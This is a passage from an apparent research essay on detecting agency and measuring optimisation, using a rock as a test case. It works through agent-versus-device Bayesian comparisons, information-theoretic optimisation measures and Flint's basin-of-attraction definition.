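| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

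The direct route to a balloon favours the agent description by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The slow route also favours it, which seems right because a system can have a goal and still get poor results. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* makes a similar point about poker, where the best player may lose through bad luck.

Some of the other results depend heavily on which agents the experimenters allowed. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because they let the goal change during the run. With a single fixed goal, the agent description would have needed 92.14 nats, more than the device description. Orseau and colleagues think that a simple rule about turning at walls removes the wall-follower's appearance of agency, though they admit that one may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". They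 may be right, but the figure of 45.55 does not test this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The figure measures only how badly the search for a balloon explains the path.

An agent that seeks variety would probably also do badly, because a list of four balloons can't include its goal. The poker paper describes agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle, which drives them to explore a wide range of actions and states. They can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, but their behaviour is much more diverse.

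Another limitation is that the formula assumes every system is either an agent or a device. In the random case, encoding the 100 moves as rolls of a fair four-sided die would take 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, slightly less than either description needs. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. Someone who required a goal to shorten the message would reject the agent description here without having to accept the device description.

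### A rock in the grid world

Orseau and colleagues did not test a rock, but their formulas apply to one. The calculations that follow are not in their paper.

The grid has no move for staying still, so the closest thing to a rock is a system that pushes "up" against a wall for 25 steps. Suppose the only wall next to it is the one above, so any other move would take it to a different cell. Suppose also that its last move before those 25 steps was "up". It is then in the same context at every step.

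If we treat the system as a device, each move starts with a probability of 1/4. After one "up", the probability of another rises to 2/5, after two it rises to 3/6, and so on until it reaches 25/28 at the last step. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these, 3! × 25!/28! = 1/3,276, and −ln(1/3,276) is about 8.1 nats.

Now suppose the rock is an agent that wants a balloon. Assume each step has one best move, which is never "up", since pushing against the wall brings no balloon closer. The rock then makes the wrong move 25 times out of 25. For a given ε, each wrong move has a probability of ε/3. Averaging (ε/3)²⁵ over all values of ε gives a probability of 1/(26 × 3²⁵), or about 30.7 nats. This figure is the same for all four balloons, and therefore for the agent mixture. The odds are almost 7 billion to 1 that the rock is a device.

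But suppose the observer adds "stay in this cell" to the list and gives each of the five goals a weight of 1/5. For the new goal, "up" is the only right move. Averaging (1 − ε)²⁵ over ε gives 1/26, and multiplying by the weight gives 1/130. The four balloon goals add almost nothing, so the agent model's log loss falls to about 4.9 nats. The odds are now 25 to 1 in favour of the rock being an agent, although its behaviour has not changed.

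| Description of the rock | Cost after 25 steps (nats) |
|---|---|
| Device | 8.1 |
| Agent that wants one of the four balloons | 30.7 |
| Agent that wants a balloon or wants to stay in this cell | 4.9 |

Watching the rock for longer makes the problem worse. After 100 pushes, the device mixture has a total log loss of 12.1 nats and the agent with five possible goals has 6.2, so the odds in favour of the agent rise to about 350 to 1. The agent does better because the goal "stay in this cell" predicts the right move from the start, while the device mixture has to learn which of the four moves the rock makes.

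The verdict therefore depends on which goals the observer admits. "Stay in this cell" seems to predict well because the observer chose it after seeing where the rock was, like the picture's single-letter name. Suppose the observer instead included a copied goal for each of the 4²⁵ possible sequences of 25 moves, about a million billion goals. With equal weights, their average gives every sequence the same probability. The agent model's log loss is then 34.7 nats, the same as a four-sided die's, so the rock counts as a device again.

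The observer could also make the device list as favourable as the agent list. Suppose it has five equally weighted rules, including "always push up", with the same allowance for errors. The device description's prediction loss then falls to 4.9 nats, the same as the agent description's. As with the coin, describing the behaviour in terms of wanting predicts it no better than the plain rule does.

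Neither correction settles which goals belong on the list. "Stay in this cell" would be a sensible goal for a sentry, so it would be odd to ban it in general. One natural compromise is to include a separate goal for each open cell, that of being in it, and to weight these goals equally. After 25 steps, the agent and device descriptions tie if the grid has 126 open cells. The rock would narrowly count as an agent in a grid with 100 open cells and as a device in one with 150, but surely the size of the room shouldn't affect whether a rock has goals.

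Orseau and colleagues suggest a more principled way to set the weights: give each rule or goal a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program, so that simpler rules and goals get more weight. However, a language that can express every device can also express an interpreter, a program that takes any goal and works out what to do. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding the interpreter to its goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the interpreter's fixed length.

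They consider penalising devices for computing time to avoid this. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ, which lowers the weight of a 20-bit goal from about one in a million to one in a trillion. The correction may be reasonable, but an observer couldn't infer it from the behaviour of a rock or a thermostat.

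The calculation also relied on "up" being the only move that kept the rock in place. If walls surround the rock on all four sides, every move leaves it in the same cell and the balloons are out of reach, so no goal on the list favours "up". The agent explanation then needs at least 34.7 nats, far more than the device explanation.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a similar case, in which a stone replaces a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The stone cannot move, so its random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. They concede that maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure they are criticising, may already handle this stone by giving a score of zero for goals that a system cannot affect.

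### Whether the verdict belongs to the observer

Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. In their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that the observer has to make a prior choice to apply each condition. For example, a wall hit by a wrecking ball could count as performing the action of falling, although it seems better to trace the action to the ball and its operator.

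We have to choose a principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues call that choice arbitrary. Without such a principle, we can say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has 20 °C as its goal, and that the rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

We can test whether attributing to the rock a wish to convince people that it is a rock helps us predict what it will do. Suppose somebody paints it to look like a loaf of bread. If it wanted everyone to recognise it as a rock, we might expect it to scrape off the paint, but ordinary physics correctly predicts that it will keep looking like bread. A defender could reply that the rock believes its disguise fools nobody, or that it knows it cannot move.

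Dennett's *Real Patterns* discusses this way of rescuing an interpretation. Someone might insist that a woman mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates, and so did not believe it was loaded. Dennett thinks we can refute an interpretation by forcing its defenders into stories like this.

Abel and colleagues could answer that preferring predictive goals is itself a choice of frame. They mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but leave comparing it with other principles to future work. They also say their argument is purely philosophical so far, with no proof or formal definition of a frame.

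Even if the result depends on a frame, observers who use the same frame will get the same answer, so it isn't just a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the track, but everyone who measures against the track gets the same speed. Any two observers who agree on the goals, rules and weights will calculate 8.1 and 4.9 nats for the grid-world rock. They can still disagree about which list to use, and the result for the rock depends on that choice.

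In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) raise a more basic doubt about whether behaviour could distinguish agents from other systems even in principle. They pair a system with an imagined environment that includes a signal for success. The system counts as perfectly rational if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes and wants.

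They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic. One direction of the proof uses an environment in which the system permanently loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour. This closely resembles the copied goal, except that the observer also copies a belief. The rock would "believe" that it will fail unless it lies still.

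They call the result a no-go theorem of sorts and direct it at the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues. If every deterministic system is optimal for something, then being optimal for something is no evidence of agency. Orseau and colleagues get a clear answer because they assume well-defined classes of agents and devices, and allow the agents only four goals. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says the theory calls into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way.

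Random behaviour does not reliably identify systems without goals either. A random policy is never the only optimal one for a system with unlimited resources, but it can be for a system with limited memory. In the absent-minded driver problem, for example, someone has to make decisions without remembering earlier ones, and the best strategy involves chance.

McGregor and colleagues' framework shows which goals and beliefs are consistent with a system's behaviour, but they acknowledge that it does not yet offer a way to tell which are better or more natural. They doubt that it is often fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must do exactly what it does, and they suspect that the solution may involve limits on rationality. Their theorem therefore rules out a test based on consistency alone, but a test based on how much a goal shortens the description of the system's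 behaviour could still work if somebody can justify the code used to write that description.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more basic, because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the rock's 25 pushes are consistent with the goals "stay in this cell", "stay beside this wall" and "keep out of the next cell". Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

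They also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is rather weak evidence about goals in general, since the networks were very simple and other ways of examining a system might work better than reading its raw weights.

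Dennett answers the charge of subjectivity by arguing that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. He defends this against an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do from the physics of our particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so it might seem that we have beliefs only for observers as limited as ourselves.

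Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict every finger movement and every vibration of the vocal cords without seeing that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. It is hard to think of a comparable pattern they would miss by not attributing desires to a rock.

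Dennett later made the same case with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly from this rule. People have shown how to build a general-purpose computer out of such cells, and Dennett imagined one that plays chess against itself.

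Predicting the chess-playing system's next move from its physics would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who treats the system as a chess player only has to look for a good move. That prediction is more likely to be wrong, but it takes far less computation, even for an observer who knows all the physics.

On this view, the observer chooses the goal, but the regularity that makes the goal useful belongs to the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer picks a set of good states for a system and its environment. The system counts as a good regulator if, from at least one starting state, the system and environment stay in good states forever. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment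 and updating them as inputs arrive.

If the observer counts a state as good whenever the rock is by the door, and nothing in the room ever moves the rock, then the rock is a good regulator by this definition. Virgo and colleagues allow such cases by accepting that the beliefs may be trivial. They hold that the observer decides what should happen, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system.

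*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter standard, under which a system clearly has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This should exclude interpretations that need a separate label for every moment, such as Putnam's reading of a rock as a computer. It would not exclude "the rock stays by the door", which needs hardly any translation. The rock's stillness is as real a pattern as any, but we can describe it completely without mentioning a goal, which is the argument against giving the rock one.

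Dennett also uses betting to explain what makes a pattern real. Two people may see different patterns in the same data and both get rich by betting on them, even if they sometimes disagree about what will happen next. Dennett thinks both patterns can then be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Someone who bet on the rock staying put because it wants to would win every time, but would struggle to find anyone to bet against because everyone already expects it to stay there. One person could bet on the thermostat's behaviour using its switching rule and another using its target of 20 °C, and both could make money from people who knew neither.

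## Comparing what happens with and without the system

An observer who cannot decide which goals to allow can instead use Bird Concept's test, which compares a room containing the system with the same room without it. Two measures express the result in bits.

### Two ways of counting bits

The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from an ordering of outcomes. The observer finds the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, then converts that share into bits:

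bits of optimisation = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

If a system reaches the second best of eight outcomes, 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached, which gives 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits and the worst would give 0.

Counting every outcome equally can give a rock a high optimisation score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several measures of this kind, and one commenter on it imagined a list of outcomes with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by a huge number of ways to break them. With a million ways, anything that obeys physics, including a rock, reaches the best of 1,000,001 outcomes and scores about 20 bits. Weighting the outcomes by a reference distribution fixes this. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, that distribution represents what the observer believes would happen if the system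 did nothing or took some default action. The share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one then becomes the probability of doing at least as well by default.

The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory that compares two whole distributions and needs no ordering. If outcome i has probability pᵢ with the system and qᵢ without it, the divergence is

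D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the 4 lowest slots, each equally likely. The probability of each of those slots rises from 1/16 to 1/4, which contributes ¼ × log₂ 4 = ½ a bit, so the total is 2 bits.

Suppose the messy room has a 0.01 probability of being tidy by evening if nobody enters it, and 0.5 if a human does. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If someone puts a rock in the room instead, the probability stays at 0.01, so both logarithms are zero and the rock scores 0 bits.

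Yudkowsky's measure gives slightly different results. A tidy room scores log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits and an untidy one scores 0, so the human averages 3.3 bits. The rock averages 0.07 bits, because the room is occasionally tidy anyway.

A more serious fault of the divergence is that it measures any kind of change, including changes that don't look like optimisation. A toddler who lowers the probability of a tidy room from 0.5 to 0.01 scores 0.9 bits. Moving a marble from somewhere in slots 1 to 4 to somewhere in slots 5 to 8 scores infinitely many bits, because the marble had no chance of being in the new slots before, even though it still has four possible places.

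### Attempts at a better measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes should arguably score higher if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. One candidate is based on the share of the default expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. But the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome never happens. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, reaching the best scores 0.8 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score to 1.6 bits.

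Wentworth suggested a different link between utility and bits, in which maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the length of a description. But the extra bits are just extra units of utility, so multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies the bits by ten. Since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, the number of bits can't give an absolute amount of optimisation.

A sequel from August 2023 sets out six formal requirements for the measure. It should vary continuously, ignore the scale and the zero point of the utility function, give 0 when expected utility does not change, rise whenever expected utility rises, and, when the observer mixes two distributions, give the weighted average of their scores. The sequel proves that any measure meeting all six is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores 0 and then rescaled. Such a measure is therefore unlikely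 to reveal anything that the utility function doesn't.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, in the same sequel, drops the requirement about averages. The score is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would produce a result at least as good as the actual one. If only tidiness counts, a human who tidies the room and also repaints it scores no higher for the repainting. When things get worse, the score is minus the smallest disturbance that would restore the default level.

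| Case, with invented probabilities of a tidy room | Yudkowsky's measure, on average (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from 0.01 to 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Rock, 0.01 throughout | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Toddler, from 0.5 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Garrabrant's measure handles the toddler best. Like the others, though, it takes the default distribution as given.

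### Where the reference distribution comes from

A commenter on LessWrong asked what an optimiser's output is supposed to be when there is no optimiser. The example was an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. If the reference is random key-pressing, any fixed sequence of inputs lasting an hour scores 36 million bits, whether it came from an expert or a cat walking on the keyboard. But keys aren't pressed at random when the player is away. If the reference is an untouched keyboard, a single key press makes the divergence infinite. Another commenter suggested using an "instinctual" player with typical habits as the reference. Wentworth treated the choice of reference as outside the scope of the work.

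The same problem arises with the heating controller that has three readings. The rock and the thermostat each score 3 bits when compared with eight equally likely policies. When they are compared with an empty socket, which never closes the circuit, the rock scores 0 bits and the thermostat scores infinitely many.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a more systematic method. The observer picks a reference agent, runs it in the same environment from the same starting conditions, and uses the resulting probabilities as the reference distribution at each time step. The reference agent may be a null agent that leaves the environment alone, such as a rock. The rock itself then scores 0 because the observer is comparing it with itself.

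However, the observer can also choose an active reference agent, such as the thermostat. Suppose the room falls below 15 °C on a winter night with a probability of 0.01 under the thermostat and 0.9 when a rock replaces it. On these invented figures, the rock scores 5.5 bits, more than twice as many as the human in the messy room. The rock would look like a strong optimiser for cold rooms, although the difference comes from removing the thermostat.

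The amount of optimisation measured also depends on what the observer knows. Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* describes space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottoms of craters nobody knew about. If an observer expected a probe to stop anywhere in a square kilometre with equal probability, and it reliably stops within a patch of 1,000 square metres, that is about 10 bits of optimisation. An observer with a map of the craters would have expected this and would count almost none. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises the same issue with an asteroid, asking how improbable its collision was if we can predict its path years in advance.

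The rock's measured effect on the air in the living room depends heavily on how precisely the observer can forecast the temperature. When brought in from the sunny terrace, the rock could warm the air by 0.13 °C. Suppose the observer's forecast without the rock follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the rock merely shifts the curve. The divergence between the forecasts with and without the rock is then about 0.05 bits. If a better thermometer improves the forecast and reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 °C, the divergence rises to 4.9 bits. The rock then counts as about a hundred times more of an optimiser, even though it warms the air by the same amount.

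In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that knowing more about how an agent works should not make it less of an optimiser. The reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had only a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, and the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. The score depends on how unlikely a tidy room would be without the robot, not on ignorance about the robot, so learning how the robot works does not change it. Becoming more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the score.

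This answers Baker's objection as long as the observer keeps what they know about the robot out of the reference distribution, which can be hard. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through streets you don't know. You know where the friend is heading, so you don't expect random turns. But to measure the friend's optimisation, you might compare the journey with one that turns at random at every junction. To build that reference, you have to ignore the fact that an agent is driving but keep everything else you know, so you must already know where the agent is. One critic concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

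Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called the default distribution "the entire problem". To say that getting a taco takes more optimisation in a desert than in Berkeley, we need to know how likely a taco is to turn up in each place, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

A participant in the discussion suggested that a controlled experiment could replace imagining alternative worlds. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot in it, then sets up the room the same way and records what happens without the robot. The same experiment works for the rock, provided that the target is something in the room.

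### When the target is the rock itself

The experiment doesn't work if the target is the rock's own condition, such as its temperature or whether it is in one piece, because the room without the rock has no rock to inspect. If the observer counts absence as failure, the rock's survival has a probability of 0 in the reference distribution. The rock then scores infinitely many bits, as does any other existing object scored on its own survival.

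The observer could keep the atoms and change their arrangement. A one-kilogram rock contains roughly 3 × 10²⁵ atoms. Suppose, very crudely, that each atom could independently be in one of two places. If all the arrangements are equally likely and the rock's actual arrangement ranks first, the rock scores about 3 × 10²⁵ bits. A heap of gravel with the same number of atoms would get the same score if its own arrangement ranked first.

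Comparing the rock with itself a moment earlier gives the opposite result. Altair calls Yudkowsky's measure the absolute optimisation of a state, and defines relative optimisation as the difference between two states' scores under the same ordering and distribution. If the rock has not changed, its relative optimisation is exactly 0. A forecast based on the rock's earlier condition gives nearly the same answer. If the observer was 99.9999% sure that the rock would still be intact, finding it intact scores about 0.0000014 bits.

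Relative optimisation seems the better guide, since optimisation happens over time and the enormous absolute score was there before the observer began watching. But if the ordering ranks rooms by their distance from 20 °C, relative optimisation also gives 0 to a thermostat that holds a room at exactly 20 °C all day. The room would have got colder without the thermostat, and a comparison with the past doesn't account for that.

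We could also compare the rock with an object that replaces it. Suppose the rock has a 0.999 probability of lasting the day in one piece, while a snowball in the same warm room has a probability of 0.001. The rock then scores about 10 bits for staying whole when measured against the snowball, but 0 when measured against an equally durable brick. The score reflects only how the rock's material differs from that of its replacement.

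*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* avoids the difficulty by ranking only states of the environment, because an agent could otherwise score well by changing its own internal state without doing much to the world. This excludes the rock's supposed optimisation of itself, but only by stipulation, and the post describes the restriction as a simplification that is not strictly necessary.

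### Goals chosen after the result

Even with a reference distribution, an observer can inflate the measure by copying the goal from the outcome. Suppose someone throws a stone into a yard with 1,024 paving slabs, each equally likely to stop it. An observer who sees where it lands and ranks that slab first gives the stone 10 bits, whichever slab it is. If the observer had ranked the slabs before the throw, the stone would have scored 1.4 bits on average. That average is still above 0, which is one reason to prefer Altair's relative version.

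The problem came up in a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One participant considered a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and suggested turning those frequencies into something like a utility function. The participant then noticed that measuring the ball's optimisation against a function taken from its typical behaviour would be circular.

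Altair considers the problem solved. Like Yudkowsky, he compares it with tossing a coin, but he uses prior probabilities instead of message lengths. Suppose the prior probability is 0.999 for a fair coin and 0.0001 for one that always lands heads. After 20 heads in a row, the odds are about 105 to 1 in favour of the second coin. A coin made to produce one particular jumbled sequence would have a far lower prior, since there are about a million possible sequences. Similarly, an observer should seldom believe in a mechanism that aims at one arbitrary slab.

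This deals with the thrown stone. It is less helpful for a rock that spends a year by the door, because staying in one place is as simple a pattern as 20 heads in a row.

Requiring the goal to be simple therefore isn't enough. A commenter on Filan's post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* recommends this requirement to avoid reading everything as "optimizing really hard for doing exactly what you're doing", and credits Vanessa Kosoy with a mathematical version. Kosoy's version requires more than a simple goal. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of g bits if every policy that does at least as well has a description at least g bits longer than the utility function and the beliefs together. A utility function copied from a policy is about as long as the policy itself, so it gives the policy no bits. The rock's policy is so short that no goal, however simple,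 could give it many bits either.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a variable in a causal model by how well the hypothesis that it is optimising a given utility function predicts its behaviour, without comparing the world to one that lacks the system. The observer can supply one utility function, a class of them, or just a set of variables that the goal might concern. The observer still has to decide which goals to allow, but at least must do so openly.

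### Rocks that matter and optimisers that don't

Even with a fixed target outside the system and an agreed reference, the comparison can pick out the wrong objects. Suppose a rock rolls into a narrow stream and dams it, so that the probability of the meadow upstream flooding in spring is 0.9 instead of the 0.02 it would be without the rock. With these invented numbers, the divergence is 4.6 bits, twice the human's score for tidying. Garrabrant's measure gives the rock 3.1 bits if the observer ranks a flooded meadow first, and −4.6 bits if the observer prefers it dry. The rock has transformed its surroundings, but hardly anyone would say it was optimising for a flood.

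Filan's bottle cap is a less extreme example. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap on, yet the cap is only a rigid object. Yudkowsky could exclude both the cap and the dam because a mechanical description of them is simpler. Filan's harder example is the liver, which is a complicated organ. Filan could not earn money without it, but it is not optimising Filan's bank balance.

One commenter replied that lids and livers are both products of optimisation, so a large difference between the worlds with and without an object might be a sign that an optimiser produced it. Filan objected that, by this reasoning, the Earth's crust would be the product of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer of them without it. The rock in the stream is a smaller counterexample, since nobody put it there.

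The comparison can also miss real optimisers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples* adapts thought experiments about moral responsibility, in which someone freely does what a hidden device would otherwise have forced them to do. Filan imagines playing Go fairly well while the champion Shin Jinseo waits unseen, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make Filan's side more likely to win, so by the with-and-without test Filan seems to be playing to lose.

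A thermostat can also score 0, like the rock, if a spare takes over whenever it fails, because the room then stays near 20 °C with or without it. The observer could remove both thermostats, but would first have to work out that the spare is part of the system being tested.

Another proposal leaves the system in place but breaks the link between its state and the state of its surroundings. In its example, a thermostat with three settings is in a room that is cold, warm or hot. At the start, the three temperatures are equally likely, and the thermostat is on high when the room is cold, low when it is warm and off when it is hot. One step later, the room is certainly warm. If the observer instead pairs the starting settings and temperatures at random, many combinations of setting and temperature are possible after that step. The uncertainty about the room and thermostat together is then 2.7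 bits, compared with 1.6 in the original case, so the thermostat gets credit for the 1.1-bit difference.

The rock in the stream scores 0 by this method because it lies in the same place whatever the water does, so there is no link to break. A rock in the living room is a harder case because its temperature follows the room's. Suppose the rock and the room are both cold, both warm or both hot, with equal probability, and neither changes noticeably in one step. Pairing their temperatures at random raises the joint uncertainty from 1.6 to 3.2 bits, so the rock scores 1.6 bits, more than the thermostat. If the observer counts only uncertainty about the room, the thermostat scores 1.6 bits and the rock scores 0.

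## Disturbing the system to see whether it recovers

Comparing the world with and without a system requires a reference distribution, and a poorly chosen one can make a rock look like a strong optimiser. In another kind of test, the observer leaves the system in place, disturbs something, for example by pushing the rock or opening a window, and watches whether things go back to how they were.

### Flint's definition

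In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move into a small set of configurations (the target configuration set) from anywhere in a much larger set (the basin of attraction), and still does so when something disturbs it on the way. Robustness describes how many aspects of the system an observer can disturb, and by how much, without stopping it from reaching the target.

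One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is 0 when x is √2. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program continues adjusting from the new value and still ends at √2. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were overwritten mid-run. A team of builders also recovers if somebody takes down a few of their walls at night.

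With the step size in Flint's code, guesses between 0 and about 15.8 lead to √2, but a guess of −1 leads to −√2, a guess of 0 never moves, and a guess of 100 makes the later guesses grow without limit. Flint's claim that the program recovers from any number the computer can represent is therefore too broad. The program still fits the definition, because Flint accepts that every basin has a rim. Flint says that a system that crosses its rim "dies".

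### A valley with twenty positions

Imagine a strip of ground with 20 positions in a row. Positions 1 to 16 form a valley whose lowest point is position 8. Positions 17 to 20 lie beyond the rim and slope down to position 20. At each step a round rock rolls one position downhill, until it stops at 8 or 20.

| Proposed target | Starting positions that lead to it | Target as a share of its basin |
|---|---|---|
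| Position 8 | 16 | 1/16 |
| Position 8 or 20 | 20 | 1/10 |
| Anywhere from 1 to 16 | 16 | 1 |

Position 8 is a small target with a large basin, so the rock and the valley together are an optimising system. Narrowing 16 positions to 1 amounts to 4 bits. If somebody moves the rock from position 11 to position 3 on its way down, it still reaches position 8 after five more steps. From the bottom, it returns after a push of up to eight positions to the right, but a push of nine takes it over the rim and it rolls to position 20.

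The target in the last row fails because a rock that starts in the valley just stays there. On flat ground every position fails for the same reason. The rock stays wherever it starts, so the basin of each position contains only that position.

A later review of Flint's essay argues that "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system still inside its basin must be heading for the target. This is right for a single push, since a rock moved to position 3 has the same future as one that started there. Disturbing a system is then just a practical way to find out how wide its basin is. But the argument doesn't cover repeated disturbances. If somebody pushes the rock one position uphill after every step, it never reaches the bottom, even though no single push takes it out of the basin.

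### The rock on a floor, in a valley, heated and chipped

The one-kilogram rock from the living room gives different results depending on what the observer disturbs.

| What the observer does | What happens next | What does the restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the rock a metre across a flat floor | It stays in its new place | Nothing |
| Tips it up slightly on one edge | It falls back | Gravity |
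| Pushes it up the side of a valley | It rolls back down | Gravity and the slope |
| Heats it to 10 °C above the air | It cools to the air's temperature | Heat flowing into the air |
| Chips 20 grams off it | It stays 20 grams lighter | Nothing |

The push across the floor counts against the claim that the rock optimises its present position. Flint reaches a similar conclusion about a rock on a beach. Chemical bonds hold the rock's molecules together, but the rock has no tendency to move from a wide range of configurations into a small one. A satellite also fails the test, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one.

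Even on a flat floor, the rock has a small basin. A cubic rock, for example, would fall back onto the same face if tilted less than 45° and onto the next face if tilted further.

The rock does return to the bottom of the valley, but mostly because of things outside it. Almost any other round stone would roll back too, and the same rock would not roll back on level ground. The rock contributes mainly its shape, and Flint notes that a ball would stop rolling to the bottom if someone turned it into a cube.

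The hot rock's temperature also recovers. A rock of this size loses half its extra heat in roughly 40 minutes, so a 10 °C difference falls to about 2.5 °C in 80 minutes. But the temperature it returns to depends on the room. If someone leaves a window open and the air falls to 12 °C, the rock cools to 12 °C. With the same window open, the thermostat runs the boiler for longer, which keeps the room near 20 °C if the boiler is powerful enough.

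The chip is the clearest case in which the rock fails to recover. By contrast, a tree that loses a branch sprouts new growth and continues towards its full size. Flint says that it can even grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. The new branches will not match the old ones, but the tree still recovers because the target set contains every arrangement of a fully grown tree. The tree's own cells restore it, using water, light and nutrients from outside. The rock has nothing comparable, and a commenter could say that it had recovered from the chip only by choosing a very undemanding target, such as "still made of granite".

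These results mostly support a remark Wentworth made in reply to aysja. He said that his post left out one necessary condition, robustness to changes in the environment, and that the rock looks like a non-optimiser because it lacks this robustness. The rock in the valley recovers from a push, but only while the environment stays the same. If somebody builds a low wall across the slope, the rock stops at the wall.

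Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A capable enough robot would lift the ball over the wall, so the valley with the robot is more robust than the valley alone. Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree, with the rolling ball near the weak end. But the robot introduces new weaknesses. Changing a single bit of its memory might disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

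### Whether almost anything qualifies

A commenter on Flint's essay objected that this definition could include nearly everything. Leaves rot from almost any starting condition, hot rocks cool to the temperature of the air, moving billiard balls come to rest, and knives get duller with use. In general, if something looks different when it is old, an observer could say it was optimising for the signs of age.

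Flint accepted that billiard balls can count as an optimising system. The essay had excluded them because moving one ball changes where they all end up, so they do not tend towards any particular arrangement. But if the target is only that every ball is still, the table qualifies, just as a ball rolling downhill does. Flint added that the purpose of the essay was to get past the idea that optimisation needs an agent and a separate thing being optimised. The two verdicts on the billiard table are compatible because they concern different targets, so a claim that a system optimises is incomplete unless it specifies the target.

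Flint did not count the rotting leaf or the cooling rock as optimising systems. Entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we observe, increases in both cases. The rock and the air have far more arrangements at a shared temperature than at different temperatures. Flint argued that the target set is therefore almost as large as the whole space, so neither case meets the requirement for a small target. He made the same argument about the universe as a whole, which is heading towards disorder, and concluded that it is at most an extremely weak optimising system.

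Another commenter pointed out that the rolling ball and the billiard table also increase entropy if we count everything. This seems to me a serious problem for the reply.

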